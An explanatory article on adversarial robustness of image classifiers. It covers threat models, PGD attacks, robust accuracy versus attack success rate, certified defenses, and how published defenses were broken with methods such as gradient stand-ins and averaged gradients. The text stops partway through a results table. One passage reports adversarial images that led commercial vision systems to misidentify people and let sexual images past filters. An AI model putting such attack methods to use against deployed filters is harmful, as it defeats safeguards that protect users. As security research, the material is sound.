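# Attack success rate and the speed of error correction in adversarial robustness research

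## Adversarial examples, defenses and how they are scored

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "horse" or "truck". *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups working independently around 2013. Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by altering its input, and Christian Szegedy's group found that changes invisible to a person could fool deep neural networks.

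Thousands of papers followed. Many proposed defenses, which other researchers often attacked and showed to be ineffective within months. Few areas of machine learning have had so many claims refuted so quickly. Research that tries to explain how models work has no comparable record, possibly in part because researchers in the two fields score claims differently.

### The allowed change

Take an image x with true label y, and a classifier f that returns a label. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ for which

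f(x + δ) ≠ y, with δ in Δ.

Here δ is the change the attacker adds, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, and note that Δ should contain only changes that preserve the true label. Otherwise an attacker could paste a truck over the horse and count the answer "truck" as an error.

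Most papers define Δ with a norm, which expresses the size of δ as a single number, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed. The max-norm (written ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 for the max-norm and 0.5 for L2, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The max-norm budget lets the attacker raise or lower each of the picture's 3,072 values (three per pixel) by at most eight steps on the original 0-to-255 scale.

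These two budgets permit quite different changes. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget could instead use all of it to change one value by half its range. A robustness figure therefore means little without the norm and budget used to measure it.

At 8/255, most attacked images still fit their true label, though apparently not all do. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would also score only about 90%.

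### What a defense claims

The budget is part of the threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defense. For defenses that use random numbers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) specify in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker knows the distribution of those numbers but not the particular draw. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but can query the model and observe its answers, or build the altered image on another model and hope that it transfers. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder.

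A defense is a model, or a component added to one, that its developers claim stays correct on adversarial examples. In practice, the claim is an accuracy figure for a stated dataset and perturbation budget. For example, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that its CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack the team tried, at a max-norm budget of 8/255. The team also released its code and invited others to attack the network. Anyone who found more adversarial examples within the same budget could lower that figure. A break is a published attack that pushes a defense's accuracy far below the claimed figure under the defense's own threat model.

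### Searching with gradients

To find an adversarial example, attackers borrow the method that trains neural networks. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small adjustment would change the loss fastest. Training moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD):

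1. Start from a random change δ within the budget.
2. Run x + δ through the model and compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has moved further than ε from its original, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model's label is wrong.

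In symbols, each round computes

δ(new) = clip(δ + α · sign(∇L)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and "clip" stands for step 4. Suppose a colour value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may start at 103 and climb to 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, and clipping returns it to 108.

An undefended network has almost no resistance to adversarial examples. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) reports that a standard ResNet-50, a common architecture, has 76.52% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0% under attack.

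A more thorough search by the attacker can lower a network's measured accuracy. With the same perturbation budget, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty. To see whether PGD was still missing much, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, although Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't rule out a few isolated points with much higher loss.

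Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights so that the model classifies the attacked images correctly. Formally, training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

with PGD approximating the inner maximum. The method is expensive: by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration nine times as costly as a normal one. Cheaper attacks can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on single-step examples, at large budgets, learned to handle those examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

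### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. The word "every" makes the exact figure intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers report the accuracy that remains after a particular attack. This figure can be too high, because the attack may have missed something, but it cannot be too low, because each adversarial example it finds is real. A certified defense supplies a bound from below. It comes with a proof, for given inputs, that no allowed change alters the answer, and its certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof goes through. Hence

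certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its stated goal. If the attack is untargeted, and the attacker tries it only on images that the model classifies correctly to begin with, the two scores carry the same information:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

where clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered images. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which fell to 45.8% under attack, so the attack succeeded on 47.5% of the images it had to change. Someone who divided by all test images, and counted those already wrong as successes, would get 54.2% from the same experiment. It pays to check the denominator. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports robust accuracy as a percentage of all evaluation images,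 while *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also gives the number of images each model gets right before any attack, 8,706 of 10,000 in one case.

Attack success rate can't be converted to accuracy for targeted attacks, because a model can give a wrong label that isn't the one the attacker wanted. Some evaluations have no accuracy figure at all. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, 2026) ran plain PGD on public image models and sent the results to six commercial systems that answer questions about pictures. Their goals included making a system mistake one person for another and getting sexual images past a filter. Success rates on these two tasks ranged from 22% to 100%, and each figure depends on what counted as success for that task.

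A low success rate may also mean that the attack was poorly suited to the defense. Suppose a defense rounds every colour value coarsely before classifying the picture. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. This is a case of what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and continue the attack. A serious test of a defense needs adaptive attacks like this one, designed against that particular defense with knowledge of how it works, and not just off-the-shelf attacks.

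### Explanation claims and correction lag

An explanation claim is a statement about why a model gave an output or what a part of it computes. One common kind is based on a heat map, which colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. If the map for a picture of a horse highlights the animal's head, the claim is that the classifier labelled the picture "horse" because of the head. Other claims are about internal components, for example that one neuron detects curved edges and that later layers use it to recognise wheels.

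Both kinds of claim can be convincing and wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model really does. The simplest heat maps use a gradient with respect to the pixels, much as PGD does, but they are harder to check. Running the model once on the altered image shows whether a PGD attack worked. Checking whether the head was the reason for "horse" would require ground truth, an independently known right answer to score the claim against, and there usually isn't one for a network trained on ordinary data.

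To compare how fast the two fields correct themselves, we can measure correction lag in both, which is the time from a claim's first public version to the first public evidence, from any source, strong enough to refute or confirm it. The first public version is the preprint if there is one, so the lag for Mądry and colleagues starts in June 2017, although the conference version appeared in 2018. If nobody has checked a claim, its lag is still running. The lag includes both the wait for someone to take an interest in the claim and the time the check took, which are hard to separate afterwards. A short lag may therefore reflect a good measure or just a motivated critic who had time to check the claim.

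### Defenses in 2026

Zhang and colleagues count adversarial training among the few defenses that withstand adaptive attacks, but note that it reduces accuracy and scales poorly. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the most robust model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack, up from 45.8% in 2017. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel found that CIFAR-10 models at this budget lose an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average loss was 17.5 points.

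Even these figures are upper bounds. Bunzel gives 62.12% for the most robust ImageNet model, while *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* gives 58.92%. If both refer to the same budget, the lower figure is closer to the true value.

More computing power alone is unlikely to make models as robust as humans. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under attack. They project that human-level performance, around 90%, would require roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 25,000 high-end processors 3,000 years.

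Certified guarantees still cover only small changes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports certifying 65.08% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, but only 35.84% at the usual 8/255, where clean accuracy fell to 53.69%. A specialised architecture reaches 40.39% at 8/255. For L2 changes, *LipNeXt* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 certificates at budgets from 36/255 to 108/255 (about 0.14 to 0.42), all below the usual 0.5.

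Adversarially trained networks are generally hard to certify. Melis and colleagues tested one that kept 41.99% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and their verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within the 1,000-second limit. Certification software can also be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that, because of flaws in its code, certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although adversarial examples existed within the certified distance.

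## Theory: what a successful attack proves and what a failed one leaves open

To call a classifier robust on an image x is to make a claim about every change in the threat model:

f(x + δ) = y for all δ in Δ.

A single δ that produces a different label refutes this, however the attacker found it. Anyone with the model and both images can verify the result by subtracting one image from the other, checking that the difference is within the budget, and running the model on the altered image. Defenses that use random numbers need repeated runs because their output for the same image can vary. Croce and colleagues exclude such defenses from RobustBench, partly because even the definition of robust accuracy changes for them.

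Proving the claim requires ruling out every δ. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore call robustness a "negative goal" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Its developers attack it, find that it still classifies 600 correctly, and claim 60% robust accuracy. A critic then publishes a new attack that leaves only 50 images correctly classified, so robust accuracy is at most 5%. The new attack succeeded on 850 of the 900 images the model originally classified correctly, or 94.4%, compared with 33.3% for the developers' attack. The developers may have reported their experiment accurately, but they mistook an upper bound on robust accuracy for its true value.

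The critic could have stopped much earlier, after finding adversarial examples for 301 of the 900 images. At most 599 images could then be robust, which contradicts the claim.

Combining attacks can also lower the upper bound. Suppose another attack looks weaker because it leaves 80 images correctly classified, but it fools the model on 20 of the 50 images that survived the critic's attack. Only 30 images have survived both, so the upper bound drops to 3%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take the worst result for each image across all attacks, rather than compare the attacks' average success rates.

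Certificates give the lower bound. If a proof covers 10 of those 30 images, robust accuracy lies between 1% and 3%, and the other 20 images remain undecided. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that the gap between the two bounds is large in practice. One reason is that most certification methods are sound but not complete. Their proofs hold, but the model may also be robust on images they fail to certify. Croce and colleagues leave certificates off their leaderboard because they often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained for certification.

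### Why the exact value is out of reach

Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and we can easily work out whether an allowed change can alter the label. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Exact verification programs search these patterns cleverly, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that none had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units, and even those networks needed a special kind of training that limited what they could learn.

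There is probably no general shortcut for confirming robustness. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding max-norm robustness for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether the model is robust on an image, and an adversarial example is the short proof of a "no". "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class. Most complexity theorists believe that for problems this hard, some true "yes" answers have no short proof. The asymmetry between refuting and confirming robustness is therefore partly mathematical, and better tools would not remove it entirely.

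Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that verification is co-NP-hard even for networks with two layers and a single output. Their proof works for any set of allowed inputs that contains a small region extending in every direction, which covers both max-norm and L2 budgets. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that approximation can also be hard. For the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values, no efficient algorithm can always estimate the smallest successful change to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of units, unless P = NP.

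These are worst-case results. A particular network may be easy to verify, especially if its designers planned for it.

### A limit that needs no attack

Some claims are impossible whatever the model. Let every colour value v lie between 0 and 1, and let the attacker have a max-norm budget of 0.5. Then

|v − 0.5| ≤ 0.5

for every value in every image, so the attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey picture. The model gives that picture one label, say "truck". For every image whose true label is something else, the grey picture is an adversarial example. Only the trucks can survive, and on a balanced test set with ten classes they make up 10% of the images. Robust accuracy at this budget therefore cannot exceed 10%. With unequal classes, the limit is the share of the largest one.

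A model that answers "truck" to every image has a robust accuracy of exactly 10% at any attack budget, so the limit cannot be lowered below 10%. A model that gives at least two different answers has a robust accuracy of zero once the budget reaches 1.0, because the attacker can then replace any image with any other.

Carlini and colleagues published this limit in 2019, along with a similar one for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no defense can require larger changes than that on a typical digit. A reader can apply either limit to a published graph without running any code. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) does this for a paper that reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5.

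The grey-image argument has no force at 8/255, where most defenses make their claims. There, critics have to find actual adversarial examples.

### What a failed attack shows

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget, or one exists and the attack missed it. The attack success rate is the same in both cases.

Random testing is especially uninformative. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker who follows the gradient may find it quickly, but only if the gradient is useful and the search runs long enough. Gradient attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on standard image datasets, but against some defenses they have needed a million. A developer who stops at 100 steps may report robustness that disappears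 at 1,000, and few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Several patterns in the results suggest a weak attack:

- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps.
- An attacker who sees only the model's answers does better than one who has the weights.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget lowers the success rate.
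- With no limit on the change, the attack still doesn't reach 100%.

Each of these signs is impossible, or nearly so, when an attack searches well, because the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. Athalye and colleagues found at least one of them in every defense they knew of that hid its gradients. But the absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could pass every item on their checklist.

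Confidence in a defense therefore has to come from failed attempts to break it. The best-known case is the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues attacked it a year after its release, but its accuracy under their attack was 47%, no lower than the claimed 45.8%. Croce and colleagues later described the defense as having withstood many thorough evaluations. Each failed attempt makes a hidden weakness less likely, but no number of them proves the claim, and a single successful attack at any time would have refuted it.

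### Certified defenses

Developers can avoid the wait by building a model for which a useful proof is possible. One approach limits how sharply the model's output can change. For example, a two-class network might produce a score f(x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other. If changing the input by a distance d can never change the score by more than K·d, then every change shorter than |f(x)|/K leaves the class unchanged. This certificate requires almost no computation beyond one run of the model.

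A small enough K is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but that K is often so large that the certified distance is tiny. Designers therefore restrict each layer so that it cannot stretch distances, which makes the network harder to train. Most such models have had 32 million parameters or fewer. *LipNeXt* scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points.

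**Randomized smoothing** places almost no restriction on the network. It turns an existing classifier, the base classifier, into a new one that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. In the version by Cohen and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value of each copy.
2. Run the base classifier on all the copies and take the most common answer.
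3. Use a fresh and much larger batch of noisy copies to calculate a lower confidence limit p on the probability of that answer.
4. If p is above one half, return the answer with the certified L2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise abstain.

For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. No change with an L2 length below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

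The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noise. Changing the image by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide, so the votes cannot differ much. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the original answer falls from p to

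Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the change. In the example, a change of length 0.5 could reduce the probability from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends. They also prove that no larger radius follows from the vote probabilities alone.

This guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may be as fragile as before, so smoothing cannot establish whether another undefended or adversarially trained network is robust. The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, using a model with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 2.0, they certified 19%, and clean accuracy was 57%. Even a radius of 1.0 is modest, allowing an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the 0-to-255 scale.

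Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to keep the chance of a false certificate at or below 0.1%. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one graphics card, and they certified a sample of 500. At that speed, the full validation set of 50,000 images would take about two months.

Certification has since come to require less computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use about 2,000 runs per image as their baseline, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up over conventional smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a substitute that needs one run for the certificate and 50 to choose the label. At a radius of 0.14, it certified 56.11% of ImageNet images, compared with 70.06% for full smoothing.

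The substitute guarantees only that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% will be approved even though an attacker has changed the model's answer. This weaker guarantee may be good enough for a company that processes millions of pictures, but it is harder to refute. One adversarial example inside a certified radius shows that an ordinary deterministic certificate is wrong, while a critic would need to collect many cases to refute a guarantee about averages.

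A valid certificate guarantees only that the model's answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. In the experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, full smoothing certified 70.06% of images, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one certificate in five was for a wrong answer. Researchers can subtract these cases because they know the true labels of their test images, but a company using the model generally doesn't know the true labels of its inputs. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the security value of certificates, that an image may already be adversarial when it arrives, and that the model may then certify the attacker's chosen label. They add that an attacker who can see the certified radius learns where not to search.

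### When refutation is quick

A critic can refute a robustness claim quickly if four conditions hold:

- **The claim is a number.** A critic can contradict "60% on this test set at 8/255", but hardly "more robust than before".
- **Both sides accept the threat model.** Without one, Carlini and colleagues argue, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. The critic then has to keep to it. If developers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack with a max-norm budget of 0.1 may be worth publishing, but it isn't a break.
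- **The code or weights are available.** Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses they tested as they did evaluating them.
- **The search is cheap.** Gradients make it so for images. Attackers who can see only the model's answers may need more than 100,000 queries.

Research on image classifiers has mostly met these conditions. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about attacks on language models, says this older work could be measured because it had clear goals, bounded attackers and open models. Explanation claims often fail the first condition because they seldom come with a number that an opponent could lower.

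The conditions make refutation possible, but somebody still has to do the work. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. However, Carlini remarked in 2024 that security researchers who think a result is wrong can break it, while researchers in most fields can only complain about it.

### Whether small changes matter

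A successful attack proves that a model's reported robust accuracy was too high, but not whether robust accuracy is worth having. If attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm, for instance, a user may reasonably prefer a fragile model with higher clean accuracy, and no attack success rate could show that preference to be wrong.

The longest-running dispute of this sort is about norms. Real attackers have no obvious reason to stay within 8/255. Someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the file as they like if the program still works. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter can rotate it, which may change nearly every pixel by a large amount. Cullen and colleagues note that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover such changes.

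Attack success rates against machine learning defenses are high by the standards of security. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compared what different fields consider a break. Cryptographers aim for an attack success rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ and regard 2⁻¹²⁷ as a failure. In machine learning, the target was one half, and the rate regarded as a failure was one. A defense that stops half of all attacks would do little against an attacker who can keep trying new images.

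Those who defend the norm-bounded setting concede much of this. Carlini and colleagues call it "highly limited". Their reply is that a model which fails on small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. The reasoning is simple if the realistic attacker can make all the small changes and others besides. Adding options can only help the attacker, so

robust accuracy against the larger set ≤ robust accuracy against the smaller set.

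Small-norm robustness is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient. Rando and colleagues add the practical argument that the setting is precise enough for researchers to measure progress and build on each other's results. They consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved after a decade, and see little hope for vaguer problems if researchers cannot solve this one.

The reply is convincing for attackers who control the pixels, such as someone uploading a file. It is weaker for someone who puts stickers on a road sign, because they cannot control every pixel a passing camera records. A model could fail the norm-bounded test and still resist the stickers. Besides security, Carlini and colleagues want to know how models behave in the worst case and how far they fall short of human perception. For the comparison with people, it makes sense to use changes that people barely notice,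 whether or not any attacker would choose them.

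## Attacks built by hand against published defenses

In 2017, 2018 and 2020, researchers tried to break a set of published defenses, designing an attack for each one. Nicholas Carlini took part all three times. The attacks broke most of the defenses, usually because the developers had tested them with attacks that suited them poorly.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and some researchers tried to detect them instead. A detector rejects suspicious images, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection.

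They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows everything about it, including its weights. The third knows how the developers trained the detector but has neither its weights nor the exact training data, so it has to attack a substitute.

Carlini and Wagner set no perturbation budget. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, by minimising

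‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ).

Here ℓ decreases as the target label's score rises above the others, and c sets the weight of ℓ relative to keeping the change small. With no limit on the change, a well-designed attack nearly always succeeds, so its success rate is not very informative. The useful measure is how much more the attacker has to change the image when a detector is in place.

Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function to fool both together. The function has eleven outputs, ten for the classes and one for "adversarial". They scaled the eleventh output so that it is the largest exactly when the detector would reject the image. If the "truck" output is the largest, the image passes the detector and the classifier labels it a truck. The attacker can then run the usual search on the merged function.

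This worked well against detectors that were themselves neural networks. One caught 98% of adversarial MNIST digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Another detector, by Metzen and colleagues, reads the classifier's internal layers and detected 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested the best version they could train against a stronger attack, still by someone unaware of the detector. It caught 81% of the adversarial examples and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

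Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border of the images, which is almost always pure black in the originals but has faint marks after standard attacks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

The hardest detector to fool used dropout, which switches off some of a network's units at random. Feinman and colleagues run the network many times with dropout and reject the image if the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples made with the merged-function attack, and it would have looked fairly robust if Carlini and Wagner had stopped there. But they found that the search was failing because the detector computes its score from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of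 magnitude, so no single value of c kept the two parts of the formula in balance. They then drew several fixed versions of the randomized network and looked for one change that made all of them give the wanted label, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this needed changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner called this the only detector they had not completely broken, and randomization the most promising direction for future work.

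Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Code for seven was unavailable, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. A rebuilt detector can be weaker than the original, and they found the detector by Metzen and colleagues very sensitive to training settings. But their copy matched the original's 99% detection rate against simple attacks, which suggests it was reasonably faithful.

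### Shattered gradients and a differentiable stand-in

ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had thirteen defense papers in 2018, by a count Athalye and colleagues gave in a later talk. They targeted the nine that claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which came in three kinds.

Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass turns the image into an answer and a loss, one layer at a time. The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies the layers' slopes until it reaches the pixels, so a single layer with a slope of zero makes the product zero. Athalye and colleagues call gradients "shattered" when a defense contains an operation whose slope is zero, undefined or wrong.

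For example, thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each colour value x, between 0 and 1, with a row of binary digits that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if x is greater than k/10, so 0.62 becomes 1111110000. Changing x from 0.62 to 0.61 leaves the digits unchanged, so the slope is zero.

The attacker needs a smooth function that behaves roughly like the encoding. Athalye and colleagues use

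min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

for digit k. At 0.62 this gives 0.52, 0.42, 0.32, 0.22, 0.12, 0.02 and four zeros. Rounding each number up reproduces the code 1111110000. (The formula in their paper rounds down, which would give ten zeros.) Unlike the digits, the first six numbers move with x, each with a slope of 1.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Send the image through the real defense, with the real encoding, and compute the loss.
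2. On the backward pass, use the slopes of the smooth function in place of those of the encoding.
3. Move the colour values and clip them to the budget, as in PGD.
4. Repeat, and test the final image on the real defense.

Suppose the network's gradient, summed over the first six digits, is −0.4. The loss then rises as the colour value falls, so the attacker lowers the colour value. Three steps of 0.01 take it from 0.62 to 0.59, within a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and the sixth digit flips from 1 to 0. Thousands of such flips across a picture can change the label the network gives it.

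Athalye and colleagues named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The approximation only guides the search, and the last step uses the real defense, so a poor approximation can make the attack miss adversarial examples but cannot produce false ones. The forward pass also has to use the real encoding. An attack that used the approximation on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

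Buckman and colleagues had designed their own attack for the encoding, and the encoded network kept 50% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10. With the stand-in, accuracy fell to 1% at half the budget and 0% at the full budget. Buckman and colleagues had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure with the original attack, then lowered it to 30% with their own, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained on examples from a weak attack, so it had never learned to handle strong ones.

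When a defense only cleans up the image before classifying it, the attacker can use an even simpler stand-in. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can give the cleaning step a slope of 1, as if it did nothing. Guo and colleagues had proposed several such steps, including JPEG compression and rebuilding the picture from patches of other images. Their strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, which the new attack reduced to zero.

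### Random defenses and averaged gradients

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify an image. Xie and colleagues resize the image to a random size and pad it with a random border. Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, switches off some of the network's units at random. Athalye and colleagues call the result stochastic gradients. Each gradient reflects one random draw, so a step that helps an attacker against that draw may be useless against the next.

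The solution is to attack the average. If r stands for the random choices, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from k draws:

∇ E[L(x, r)] = E[∇L(x, r)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇L(x, rᵢ).

In expectation over transformation, the attacker computes the gradient several times at each step of PGD, with fresh random choices each time, and moves the pixels in the direction of the average. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to reduce the accuracy of a model defended by stochastic activation pruning to 0%, with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

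Because a randomized defense can fail by chance, Athalye and colleagues also used a stricter test that counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Accuracy under this rule was still below 10% for stochastic activation pruning, and 0% for the random resizing of Xie and colleagues. In Xie and colleagues' own tests, the strongest attack used a small fixed set of random choices and left accuracy at 32.8%. They had dismissed an attack over many more choices as "computationally impossible".

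### Vanishing gradients and a change of variables

A third group of defenses runs a long calculation on the image before classifying it. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of every step in that calculation. A hundred steps with a slope of one half give a product of about 10⁻³⁰, a vanishing gradient that is too small to guide an attack. Slopes above 1 give enormous products instead, called exploding gradients.

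Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture G(z). Given an image x, the defense searches for the z whose picture is closest to x, then classifies that picture in place of x. The generator is meant to produce only normal digits, so the attacker's change should disappear. The search takes many steps of gradient descent, and an attacker who tries to compute gradients through all of them fails.

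A change of variables avoids the search. The attacker stops adjusting pixels and adjusts z, looking for a picture that the generator can draw, that lies close to x, and that the classifier gets wrong:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)).

If the defense searched perfectly, it would pass G(z) on unchanged, because G(z) is already one of the generator's images. The gradients now pass through the generator only once, so they don't vanish. The attack's search succeeded on every image, with an average change of 0.0027 (adjusted for image size), compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier.

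However, this attack broke only an idealised version of Defense-GAN. The real search is imperfect and slightly changes even the generator's own pictures, which was enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then returned to the stand-in, treating the whole search as a step with a slope of 1, and succeeded on 45% of images, their only partial break. They used the same stand-in against PixelDefend, a similar defense by Song and colleagues, and reduced its accuracy from 46% to 9%.

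### Results of the 2018 attacks

The table lists eight of the nine defenses. The L2 figures adjust for image size, so they are not comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Athalye and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Data and budget | Developers' own test | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, max-norm 0.031 | 50% accuracy | 0% |
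| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | Over 60% accuracy | 0% |
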